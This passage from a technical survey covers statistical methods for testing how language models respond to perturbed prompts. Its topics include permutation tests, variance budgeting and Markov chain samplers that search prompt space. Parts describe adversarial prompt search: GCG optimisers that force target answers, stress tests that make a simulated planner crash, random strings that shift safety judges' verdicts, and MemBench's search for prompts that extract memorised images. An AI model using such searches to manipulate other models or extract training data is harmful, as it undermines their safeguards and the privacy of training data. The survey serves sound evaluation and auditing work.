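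| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss under the worst perturbation of its kind, so a typical perturbation causes a smaller loss. Paraphrases seem harmless for most models, but a language model wrote them and, Romanou and colleagues suggest, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Stability under machine-written paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of stability under the wordings people choose.

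Perturbations also interact. Some pairs cut the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the same two changes could have quite different effects when applied in the opposite order. If a program applies several changes to a prompt, their number and order are part of the reference distribution, and the evaluator should report them.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) uses random strings to test language models that act as judges, for example by classifying responses as safe or unsafe. Each trial adds 64 random letters and digits to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), inside a tag that tells the model to ignore them. The paper uses random strings rather than paraphrases because the exact wording of a prompt or policy can legitimately decide whether content is a violation. For example, a judge could be right to give different verdicts under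 a ban on "instructions for" making a weapon and a ban on "information about" making one. Adding a random string doesn't change the policy, so it can't justify a different verdict.

This is a good reason not to count every verdict that changes after a paraphrase as an error. But random strings can't replace paraphrases, because they don't show how a model handles the many ways people word the same request.

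### Random differences between responses

The main statistical mistake in perturbation studies is to attribute random variation in a model's responses to the perturbation. Suppose a model refuses a request 30% of the time, whether or not the prompt contains a typo. If an evaluator sends each version once, the model will refuse exactly one of them 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though the typo has no effect.

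Greedy decoding reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the software and hardware that run a model can produce slightly different results each time. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

In *Jagged Judges*, judges departed from their original verdict in 6.8% of trials with a random string, averaged over nine models, and in 4.9% of trials that repeated the identical prompt, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Nearly three quarters of the changes would therefore probably have happened without any string. For Grok-4.1 Reasoning, the least stable judge, the rates were 11.8% and 11.7%, so the string made practically no difference. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the most stable, they were 2.4% and 1.1%. The test items were deliberately borderline, so both rates are probably lower on ordinary content.

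For a yes-or-no behaviour, the evaluator can collect many responses to each version of the prompt and compare the two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 350 responses to each version. For free text without an obvious behaviour score, the evaluator needs another way to compare the two sets of responses.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

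Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose such a method, which needs only the responses and an embedding model. It works as follows:

1. Draw k responses to the original prompt and k responses to the perturbed prompt.
2. Convert every response to an embedding. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of original responses, which shows how much responses vary by chance, and then of each original response with each perturbed one.
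3. Measure how far the two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum. The result is the effect size, ω.
4. Pool all 2k responses, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate ω again. Repeat this B times. The resulting values form the null distribution, which shows the effect sizes to expect if the perturbation does nothing.
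5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of random splits with an ω at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B).

The random splits shuffle whole responses rather than individual similarities because similarities that share a response are not independent. With k = 20, there are 190 pairs of original responses and 400 mixed pairs, but only 40 calls to the target model. The splits reuse these responses, so they add almost no computation.

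Suppose 12 of 999 random splits give an ω at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But an evaluator who tests eight perturbations, none of which has any effect, has a 34% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests the threshold becomes 0.00625, and 0.013 is no longer below it. The evaluator also needs enough splits, because with only 99 the p-value can't fall below 0.01 and no perturbation could meet the corrected threshold, however large its effect.

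The method can miss a change in behaviour because it never compares the perturbed responses with one another. Suppose the model refuses the original prompt half the time and never refuses the perturbed one. In half the pairs of original responses, both refuse or both comply. In half the pairs of one original and one perturbed response, both comply. If refusals resemble each other about as closely as compliant responses do, the two sets of similarities look the same, and the test can miss the disappearance of every refusal. Counting refusals would show the drop from 50% to 0%, so scoring the behaviour directly is safer when the evaluator already knows which behaviour matters.

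### Results with medical prompts

In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the responses unchanged and four non-medical roles (a comedian, a child, a robot from the future and a reviewer for a machine-learning conference) to change them. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests of medical roles was significant at the 5% level, while five of the eight tests of non-medical roles were. With seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests of medical roles and 6 of 28 tests of non-medical roles were significant, so these models did not show the expected pattern.

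These counts treat each test separately. Of the five positive results for the larger models, only the comedian with GPT-4 (p < 0.001) is certain to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight roles. The comedian's effect size (ω) was 0.32. The doctor's was 0.22 but not significant, so an ω of about 0.2 is evidently common by chance at this sample size and does not indicate a fifth of the maximum effect.

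The second case study asked for advice on cardiovascular disease for invented patients. Some perturbations, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group, should. The share of the first kind that the test detects is the model's false-positive rate, and the share of the second kind is its true-positive rate. Phi-3 did best with a 1% tolerance for false positives, and Mistral-7B did best with 5%. The third study kept the prompt fixed and replaced the model. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 gave responses that differed significantly from GPT-4's.

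The findings depend heavily on the choice of embedding model. In the role experiment, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all of them did with each of three alternatives. The comedian and the child still had the largest effects with all three, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the finding that medical roles have no effect. Prompt length also matters, since none of the eight roles had a detectable effect in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens.

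### Rephrased alignment evaluations

In mid-2026, participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers spent five days testing whether rephrasing prompts changes the results of alignment evaluations, which measure undesirable behaviour such as dishonesty. They ran 14 models on tests of honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini varied a few base prompts in 26 ways, from adding typos to changing the tone. Each model answered each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and other language models scored the responses.

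The participants expected more capable models to be more stable and changes of tone to matter more than typos. The data were too noisy and inconsistent to support either idea, and effects found in one model or test usually did not appear in others. One exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical raised sycophancy, mainly in less capable models, although a few Llama models accounted for much of that trend. In the sycophancy test, nearly all models changed more under rephrasing than under plain repetition, but the evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests.

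This much noise is unsurprising because the honesty and persuasion tests had only two base prompts each. The rate for each variation was therefore based on eight responses, with a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. Also, with 1,092 combinations of model, test and variation, about 55 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The project provides stronger evidence that such studies need larger samples than it does about whether models are stable.

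### More variants or more responses

With a limited budget, the evaluator must choose between more variants and more responses to each. The variance formula from Wang carries over to a single seed question. With V variants and R responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

B/V + W/(V · R),

where B is the variance between variants and W is the average variance within a variant.

An experiment by Faghih and colleagues lets us calculate both parts. They gave four models seven wordings of each of about 400 questions and drew five responses to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, responses to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than repeated responses to the same wording. For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

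Two responses to one wording disagree with an average probability of 2W, and two responses to different wordings with a probability of 2(B + W). This gives W = 0.033 and B = 0.053, so about 62% of the variance for a given question lies between wordings. With 20 calls per question, the typical standard errors are:

| Variants | Responses to each | B/V | W/(V · R) | Standard error, percentage points |
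|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0530 | 0.0017 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0017 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 6.6 |

Even an unlimited number of responses to one wording would leave an error of 23.0 points, because they would measure the rate for that wording and the evaluator wants the rate across wordings.

Repeating one prompt also makes a model look more dependable than it is. When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts over five wordings instead of repeating one, the chance that all five answers were correct fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, and the chance that at least one was correct rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Using several wordings need not increase the total number of prompts. On most of their benchmarks, asking half the questions in two wordings each gave an average about as precise as asking every question in one wording.

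However, any comparison has to use the same number of wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases rose to five. Adding paraphrases can never lower that count, but it does not in itself tend to raise the share of wordings that fail.

The split between B and W varies with the behaviour score. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 responses per model and prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and differences between responses to the same prompt for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. (Some of the prompts assigned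 a persona or gave an example, so the 36% is more than the effect of wording alone.)

An evaluator who draws only one response per variant can't separate the effect of the perturbation from random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half the variance in most open-weight models to perturbations, but they call this an upper bound because it includes that random variation.

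Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on its own. In a set of 141 safety ratings, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that the wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% of the variance by itself and another 12% through its interaction with the choice of judge. The choice of judge alone contributed 44%. Using three wordings and three judges, without repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats brought only a further 5% reduction, at 120 times the cost. The paper recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from before spending the main budget.

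### Searching for the worst combination

An evaluator can also use an algorithm to choose which perturbations to combine. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) does this with adaptive stress testing, which researchers had already used to look for failures in aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. The tested models receive a description of a simulated highway and choose an action, such as accelerating or changing lanes.

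The algorithm has nine possible moves. It can select a cautious or an aggressive system prompt, remove any of four types of sensor reading, remove the worked examples, add sensor noise or shuffle the details. Each setting has one system prompt and keeps at least one type of sensor reading, so there are 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 settings. Monte Carlo tree search builds combinations one move at a time and returns more often to branches that have given higher rewards. It draws five responses at each new setting, and its reward is the increase in a score for undesirable behaviour, which measures either how much the five chosen actions vary or how badly the simulated car would fare.

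Chakraborty and colleagues searched 20 traffic situations. In the most thorough search, the five responses included more than two different actions at 60% of the visited settings for Llama 3.2 3B, 52% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24% for Qwen 3 8B. Not all of this variation is error, since a planner that loses a sensor may have good reason to act differently. Searches limited to about 60 settings gave similar shares, and they conclude that a partial search is efficient. But if the search were good at finding unstable settings, a partial search should give a higher share than a nearly complete one. On this measure, 60 random settings would probably have done about as well. Searches for crashes were more useful because they yielded prompts that made Qwen crash in new situations, though not consistently.

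With only 240 settings, an evaluator could run them all and weight each by how often those sensors fail in practice. This would give a rate under a stated distribution, unlike the share of settings visited by a search. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that collecting five responses at every setting in 20 situations would take 24,000 model calls and could cost more than $100.

Any search for the worst case also picks out settings that failed often by chance. If the true failure rate were 10% at all 240 settings, about two of them would still show three or more failures in five responses. An evaluator who reported only those two would claim a failure rate of at least 60%. Sampling new responses at the selected settings would correct the mistake. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem in the search for the best prompt, where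 the top-ranked prompt frequently changed between evaluations, especially on small budgets.

Building a test set can also introduce selection. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has 315 families of five prompts, each with a seed and four variants. It includes a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it at least once. This makes the test demanding, but the failure rate on these variants is not an estimate of the rate on random variants of the same seeds.

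### The limits set by the seeds

Independent perturbation measures how sensitive a model's behaviour is near the seeds the evaluator chose. Even there, the result depends on the program that makes the variants. Faghih and colleagues give every wording equal weight and acknowledge that their wordings only approximate those of real users.

Suppose a failure occurs on 1 in 1,000 prompts, all on one narrow topic. An evaluator draws 100 seeds at random and makes 50 variants of each. There is a 90% chance that no seed concerns that topic, in which case none of the 5,000 variants will show the failure. An evaluator who treated them as 5,000 independent prompts would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.06%, when it is 0.1%. If all variants of a seed behave alike, the 5,000 responses provide only as much information as 100 independent prompts, and the correct upper limit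 is about 3%. To lower this limit, the evaluator needs more seeds or a method that can move away from the original ones, because more variants of the same seeds would not help.

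## Markov chains that edit prompts token by token

A Markov chain can move away from its seed prompt because each edit starts from the current prompt instead of the original one. After a few hundred accepted edits, the prompt may have no words in common with the seed. But the evaluator has to apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which requires the probabilities of proposing each edit and its reversal. Both are easy to calculate when an edit changes a single token.

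### Replacement, insertion and deletion

Most of these chains use up to three kinds of move: replacing one token with another, inserting a token, and deleting a token. A chain that only replaces tokens keeps the prompt at its original length. With insertions and deletions, a chain can get from any prompt to any other, in the worst case by deleting every token and inserting the new ones one at a time.

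Samplers usually draw the new token from a language model that takes the surrounding text into account, because a uniform draw from the vocabulary would rarely fit. If only 20 of 100,000 tokens fit a particular slot, uniform draws would propose a fitting one about once in 5,000 attempts. Here t(new) is the probability the language model gives the new token in its slot, t(old) is the probability it gives the token already there, n is the number of tokens in the current prompt, and r, i and d are the probabilities of choosing a replacement, an insertion and a deletion.

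| Move | Probability of proposing it | Probability of proposing its reversal | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | r · t(new) / n | r · t(old) / n | t(old) / t(new) |
| Insertion | i · t(new) / (n + 1) | d / (n + 1) | d / (i · t(new)) |
| Deletion | d / n | i · t(old) / n | i · t(old) / d |

The acceptance probability for a move from q to q' is π(q')/π(q) times the correction factor, capped at 1. The position terms cancel in every row. For example, the program chooses among n + 1 slots when it inserts a token, and among the n + 1 tokens of the longer prompt when it reverses the insertion by deleting one.

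Suppose the program chooses insertions and deletions equally often, and the sampling target is proportional to the joint probability of the prompt and a particular answer. Suppose also that an insertion lowers the natural logarithm of this joint probability by 2, and that the proposer gave the new token a probability of 0.05. The acceptance ratio is e⁻²/0.05 = 0.135/0.05 ≈ 2.7, so the chain accepts the insertion. Without the correction for the proposal probability, it would accept the insertion only about 14% of the time. The chain should accept the reverse deletion with probability 1/2.7, or 37%, but without the correction it would always accept it. Together, the two errors would give the longer prompt one-twentieth of its correct weight relative to the shorter one, so the chain would drift towards short prompts.

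If the proposer is the same left-to-right language model that supplies the prompt's probability, the value of 2.7 is the change in the probability of everything after the token, including the answer. This is because the new token multiplies the joint probability by t(new), and the correction divides by t(new) again. In the example, the token itself lowers the log probability by 3 (ln 0.05 ≈ −3). The total fell by only 2, so the rest of the text became e¹ ≈ 2.7 times more probable.

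### Origins in sentence generation

The three moves come from work on generating sentences. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *CGMH*, wanted sentences that were fluent and also met a constraint, such as containing given keywords or staying close in meaning to an original. Their sampling target multiplies a language model's probability for the sentence by a score for the constraint, and their program chooses each move a third of the time. One of their chains paraphrased a question like this:

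| Move | Sentence after the move |
|---|---|
| Start | what movie do you like most |
| Replace "what" with "which" | which movie do you like most |
| Delete "most" | which movie do you like |
| Insert "best" | which movie do you like best |
| Replace "like" with "think" | which movie do you think best |
| Insert "the" | which movie do you think the best |
| Insert "is" | which movie do you think is the best |

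The sentence is awkward for two steps before it becomes good, so an algorithm that accepted only improvements might well have stopped at "which movie do you like best".

In Miao and colleagues' paraphrasing experiments, the chain accepted 100% of replacements, 8% to 11% of insertions and 3% to 5% of deletions. Replacements always succeed because the program holds all other words fixed and draws the new word in proportion to the sampling target. Then t(new) is proportional to π(q') and t(old) to π(q), so the acceptance ratio is 1. This special case of Metropolis–Hastings is called Gibbs sampling. The program has to evaluate the sampling target for every candidate word, so Miao and colleagues first cut the vocabulary to a shortlist. An evaluator has to run the target model for each word on the shortlist.

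The starting point mattered a great deal. The chain took about 150 steps to turn a bare list of keywords into a fluent sentence. For paraphrases, chains that started from random words still did poorly after 100 epochs, so Miao and colleagues started from the original sentence (a "warm start").

Masked language models such as BERT are attractive as proposers because they learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, and both neighbours of a slot should influence the choice of a new word. Using their predictions directly for Gibbs sampling assumes that the predictions all come from a single distribution over texts. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) shows that this assumption can fail. Its example has two tokens, each either a or b. Given the second token, the model predicts with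 99% probability that the first is the same. Given the first token, it predicts a and b equally for the second. No joint distribution fits both predictions, because the first implies that the tokens nearly always match and the second implies that they are independent.

Goyal and colleagues therefore use the masked model only to propose words, which they accept or reject by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. On German-to-English translation, the uncorrected sampler got worse the longer it ran. It averaged 9 on BLEU, a 100-point scale for overlap with a human translation, while a corrected sampler averaged about 25.

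The same experiments show that an acceptance rate can be misleading. The corrected chains accepted about 90% of proposals, but only 11% to 13% of proposals changed the sentence, because the masked model usually proposed the word that was already there. Masking several words at once raised that share to about 40%. An evaluator should therefore count the moves that change the prompt.

### MemBench: prompts that trigger memorised images

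Researchers soon began probing models by editing their inputs one token at a time. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) describes a search for inputs that make a dialogue model produce a given sentence. The search always keeps the best token it finds for each position. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) uses Metropolis–Hastings to edit test inputs for text classifiers.

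Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, used Gibbs sampling to probe models that turn text into images. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. For some prompts it reproduces an image from its training data almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from. The behaviour score D measures how much the prompt changes the model's first denoising step, averaged over starting noises. It is cheap because the model doesn't have to finish the image, and with four starting noises it ranks a triggering prompt above an ordinary one about 99% of the time. The algorithm works as follows:

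1. Start with a sentence made entirely of masked words.
2. Mask a random position and take the words that BERT considers most probable there.
3. Compute D for the prompt with each of these words, and choose one with probability proportional to exp(D/K), where K is a temperature.
4. After a fixed number of steps, take the highest-scoring prompt the chain has visited. If its score is below a threshold, continue.

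Hong and colleagues then generated 100 images from each candidate prompt, looked for clusters of near-identical images, searched the web for their sources and had people verify the matches. They also started the algorithm from known trigger prompts to produce more. They collected 3,000 trigger prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 325 and 210 in the largest earlier collection. Many prompts trigger the same image, so there are only 151 and 55 distinct memorised images.

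Finding a memorised image took 2.08 hours on one GPU. The next best method for searching prompts took 3.81 hours, and picking the highest-scoring prompts from 13 million written by users took 5.7 hours. Two other search methods found no memorised images.

MemBench is a good search method, but its output can't be used to estimate a rate. Its sampling target has no term for how probable a prompt is, so only BERT's shortlist steers the search towards fluent prompts. The shortlist also makes the Gibbs sampler slightly inexact. When a word's neighbours change, the word can drop off the shortlist for its position. The chain can then replace that word but can't restore it in one step, which violates detailed balance. Keeping only the highest-scoring prompt also discards the proportions that a sampler is meant to produce. These problems don't matter for collecting verified examples, which is what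 Hong and colleagues wanted to do.

### BayesPrompt: from an answer back to a question

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, include the missing term. They start with an answer and sample questions that could have led to it, from the posterior

P(q|a) ∝ P(a|q) · P(q),

where P(a|q) is the probability that the target model gives answer a to question q, and the prior P(q) is the probability of the question itself. The target model is Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, which they fine-tuned on NQ-OPEN, a dataset of questions with short answers. The fine-tuned model supplies both P(a|q) and P(q). They also trained a reverse model on the same data with the order of all tokens reversed, so that it starts from an answer and generates a question from its last token to its first.

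Each chain begins with a question that the reverse model generates from the answer. At every step, the program chooses a replacement with probability 0.6, or an insertion or a deletion with probability 0.2 each. A replacement changes one or two tokens. New tokens come either from the forward model, which uses the text to the left of the slot, or from the reverse model, which uses the text to the right and the answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues keep only the final question of each run. The main comparisons use new tokens from the forward model.

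The prior, as written in the paper, omits a factor for the probability that the question ends where it does, which is needed when prompts vary in length. Without this factor, the posterior is well defined only if long questions make the answer improbable enough, or if the program limits the length.

Several earlier papers treat prompt learning as sampling, although Nando Tezoh and colleagues write in BayesPrompt that they know of none. *Reprompting* (Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic, 2023) used an approximate form of Gibbs sampling to find worked solutions to include in prompts. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) sampled a posterior over prompts with Metropolis–Hastings, using a language model to rewrite them. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026), which appeared a month before BayesPrompt, sampled a posterior over instructions token by token, using gradients to guide the proposals.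 BayesPrompt differs from all three in combining a reverse model with moves that change the prompt's length.

### Results on 371 questions

The main experiment takes 371 question–answer pairs from NQ-OPEN and compares the chain with three optimisers:

- GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. It maximises P(a|q) alone.
- GCG-Reg does the same but includes the prior in its objective.
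- GD-PEZ adjusts vectors by gradient descent and maps them to the nearest tokens.

The optimisers started from random strings of ten tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues measured confidence by P(a|q) and fluency by P(q), and compared the resulting prompts with the real questions on both. GCG's prompts scored far higher than the real questions on confidence, but they were not fluent. Prompts from GCG-Reg and GD-PEZ roughly matched the real questions in confidence but also fell well short in fluency. The chain's prompts came closest to the real questions in fluency, with modestly lower confidence.

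The real question for the answer "Roger Federer" was who has won the most Wimbledon singles titles. The chain recovered "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", while GCG-Reg produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel".

A language-model judge then picked the most plausible question for each answer. It picked the chain's question 329 times, against 6 for GCG-Reg, 13 for GCG and 23 for GD-PEZ. The judge's instructions weighted relevance most heavily but also mentioned naturalness and non-English characters, so this is partly a second measure of readability. The chain's questions mostly scored 0.9 to 1.0 on grammar, while the optimisers' scores peaked between 0.4 and 0.5.

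### Why prompts become unreadable without a prior

Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute unreadable prompts to the missing prior, and a count of the possible strings supports this explanation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Suppose that 10²⁰ of them are readable, and that a readable string is a billion times more likely than an unreadable one to make the model give the answer. Among the strings that work, unreadable ones would still outnumber readable ones by 10²¹ to 1. An objective that contains only P(a|q) does not favour either kind of working string, so a search will almost certainly end at an unreadable one.

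The mix of tokens in such prompts fits this account. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) measured how evenly prompts use their vocabulary, on a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common. Optimised prompts scored 0.90 and 0.93 for two models, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for the natural prompts they imitated. Optimised prompts also contained more tokens that were rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned too little about these rare tokens, which could give the tokens more influence during optimisation.

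Many tokens in these prompts have little effect on the output. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (*Evil twins are not that evil*, 2024) found that the last token strongly influences the output, while the earlier tokens include keywords loosely related to it and filler that can be replaced with unrelated tokens. They could remove some tokens altogether, and suspect the optimiser included these only because it had to use a fixed number of tokens. Under a prior over prompts, a useless token usually makes the prompt less probable, so a chain that can delete tokens will tend to delete it.

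But the prior can't be the whole explanation, because GCG-Reg includes it and still produced gibberish from a random start. The main comparison gave a warm start only to the chain. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues also started the optimisers from questions generated by the reverse model, the picture changed:

| Method | Prior included | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | Very confident, not fluent | More fluent, but still far from real questions |
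| GCG-Reg | Yes | Confidence near real questions, not fluent | Broadly comparable to the chain on both measures |
| Markov chain | Yes | Not reported | Closest overall to real questions |

The prior and the starting point both matter. The chain keeps a small lead over GCG-Reg when both start warm, a much weaker result than 329 wins to 6. The judge compared the chain only with optimisers started from random strings. Running the chain from a random start would show how much of its success comes from sampling, and the results of Miao and colleagues suggest that the chain could do badly from there.

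### What the recovered questions elicit

The paper prints what appears to be the model's own response next to each recovered prompt. In the 13 examples that compare the chain with randomly started optimisers, the chain's question gets the intended answer twice. For one target, the year Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, the chain recovered "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?", and the printed answer is a date in 1998. Thirteen displayed examples can't establish a success rate, but they show that a readable question doesn't always get the answer it was sampled for. This is compatible with the confidence results, since a small model may give the right answer a low probability even for the real question.

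Poor mixing may partly explain this, but a perfect sampler could also return such vague questions. Suppose a specific question has a prior probability of e⁻⁴⁰ and elicits the answer half the time, while a vague one has a prior probability of e⁻³⁰ and elicits it once in 1,000 attempts. The vague question gets about 44 times as much weight in the posterior. This weighting is correct if the evaluator wants to know which question probably led to an observed answer. An evaluator who wants prompts that reliably elicit the answer can give P(a|q) more weight, for example by squaring it, which amounts to a temperature of 0.5. The specific question then gets about 11 times as much weight as the vague one.

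The posterior also applies to only one exact string, so "Federer" and "Roger Federer" have different posteriors. A score for a behaviour such as flattery would have to cover its countless forms, which P(a|q) for a single response would not do.

Zhou and Ou found a related problem with instructions sampled from a posterior based on six examples per task. Average accuracy across 24 tasks rose from 60.0% to 63.2%. In one task, however, the instruction's posterior probability rose enormously while accuracy on new cases fell from 81% to 49%, because the new instruction contained a length limit that probably fitted only the six examples. Evaluators who score prompts on a few cases should expect the same problem and check the prompts on new cases.

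### Is the chain mixing?

The BayesPrompt chains accepted only about 2% of proposals. Nando Tezoh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chains start in regions of high probability, where only small, precise changes succeed. That may be true, but forward proposals would lead to many rejections anyway. The forward model picks a token using only the words before it, and the acceptance test then depends entirely on how well the later words and the answer fit with that token. After "who won the", for example, the model may give a high probability to "world", which doesn't fit before "french grand prix".

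At this rate, an accepted edit takes about 50 runs of the target model. A Gibbs step with a shortlist of 50 words takes the same number, so a low acceptance rate isn't necessarily wasteful. But it does mean the chain needs many steps to move far from its starting prompt.

As evidence of good mixing, the paper reports that chains with forward proposals and chains with reverse proposals reached the same average joint probability. But all the chains started from questions generated by the reverse model, so their agreement shows only that the choice of proposer makes little difference from that starting point. The chains might still miss other kinds of question that lead to the same answer, which is why standard checks use widely separated starting points. Averaging over 371 questions can also hide this problem, because two chains stuck at different questions of similar probability would look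 the same in the average.

An experiment by Zhou and Ou shows how a warm start can trap a chain. The task was to recover a missing line of a Chinese poem by Li Bai from the line after it. They started from the model's suggestion, the poem's first line, but the correct answer was the third. A single chain edited the six tokens one at a time for 4,000 rounds and never found a better line than the one it started with. To reach the correct line, it would probably have had to pass through mixtures of the two lines, which have low probability because they make little sense.

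They then ran nine chains at temperatures from 1 to 2. Hotter chains accept improbable texts more readily, and chains at neighbouring temperatures can swap texts under a rule that keeps each chain's target distribution unchanged. With this method, called parallel tempering, the chain at temperature 1 found the correct line. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report no comparable test, so it is unknown whether their chains were trapped in the same way.

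Keeping only the final state further limits the results. If a chain has converged, its final question is a valid draw from the posterior, but one draw per answer gives almost no information about the spread of questions behind that answer. Yet the paper's conclusion stresses that the method can sample this distribution. An evaluator would need many well-separated states to estimate what share of the questions behind "Roger Federer" mention Wimbledon. At a 2% acceptance rate, 1,000 steps provide about 20 edits of one or two tokens each, which may be too few to turn one question into a substantially different one.

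## Markov chains with a language model as proposer or chooser

A sampler can have a language model rewrite the whole prompt in one step instead of editing tokens, which changes the prompt's topic, tone and length while keeping it fluent. But the Metropolis–Hastings rule uses the ratio Q(x|x')/Q(x'|x), so the sampler needs the probability that the model would rewrite the new prompt x' as exactly the old prompt x.

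If the rewriter is an open model that produces the new prompt directly, the program can use its token probabilities to calculate the probability of rewriting each prompt into the other. But providers of closed models sometimes withhold token probabilities. If the rewriter writes a critique first, the probability of the rewrite is a sum over every critique it could have written, and there are far too many to add up.

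One kind of large move avoids the calculation. Suppose the reference distribution is a language model's own distribution over texts. The program cuts the current prompt at a random token and lets the same model write a new ending. The probabilities of the two endings appear in both p(x')/p(x) and the proposal ratio, and they cancel. As Dorman and colleagues show for responses, this leaves the acceptance probability

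min(1, exp((s(x') − s(x))/T) · L/L'),

where L and L' are the lengths of the old and new texts. The factor L/L' is there because any particular cut is less likely in a longer text. The program needs no token probabilities at all, only a model that can continue a given text. Karan and Du regenerate responses in a similar way, but they sample from a power of the model's distribution, so they still have to calculate likelihoods.

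### Textual Bayes

The rewriter in Textual Bayes, which Ross and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, does write critiques first. The prompt θ is a standing instruction, such as "think step by step", and Ross and colleagues treat it as the unknown parameter of a statistical model. Given a set D of questions with known answers, they want to sample from

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D|θ),

where p(D|θ) is the probability that the model gives all the right answers when it follows θ. For the prior p(θ), a person describes in ordinary language what the prompt should contain, for example the purpose of the task and the structure of the output. A language model receives this description and an instruction to write a prompt that fits it. The prior probability of θ is the probability that the model would write θ.

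Each step of their algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings through LLM Proposals, goes like this:

1. A language model criticises the current prompt for how well it fits the description and how well it works on the training questions. A further call revises the prompt. (This is TextGrad, an existing method for optimising prompts.)
2. The program estimates the prior, the likelihood and the proposal probabilities in both directions.
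3. It accepts or rejects the revision using the full ratio.

The estimates in the second step are rough. They use one randomly chosen training question in place of the whole set, with its likelihood raised to the power of 10 or 100, and one sampled piece of reasoning in place of all possible reasoning. Where OpenAI's models don't provide probabilities, an open model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, provides them instead.

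Using a single critique need not cause an error. Detailed balance still holds if the program computes the forward probability with the critique that produced the revision, and the reverse probability with one fresh critique of the new prompt. The acceptance rate will be low, however, because a fresh critique will rarely lead back to the old prompt word for word. Using another model's probabilities is more serious, because the ratio then corrects for how Llama tends to rewrite prompts, while an OpenAI model makes the proposals.

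The experiments compare Textual Bayes with four alternatives: a fixed prompt, TextGrad alone, paraphrased questions and varied system messages. Each method produced ten answers per question, and its confidence was the share of those answers that agreed. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Test | Accuracy, best alternative | Accuracy, Textual Bayes | Calibration error, best alternative | Calibration error, Textual Bayes |
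|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 competition problems | 12.6% | 15.0% | 19.7% | 22.0% |
| SimpleQA, 100 factual questions | 47.8% | 48.6% | 17.7% | 15.4% |
| QASPER, 100 questions about papers | 59.7% | 60.9% | 21.6% | 17.7% |

Accuracy improves by only about one standard error on SimpleQA and QASPER, and by less than one problem out of 30 on AIME. The improvement in calibration on the two larger tests is more convincing. For example, when asked for the population of Lesbury, England, the model gave the same wrong number in seven of ten answers with TextGrad and in four of ten with Textual Bayes.

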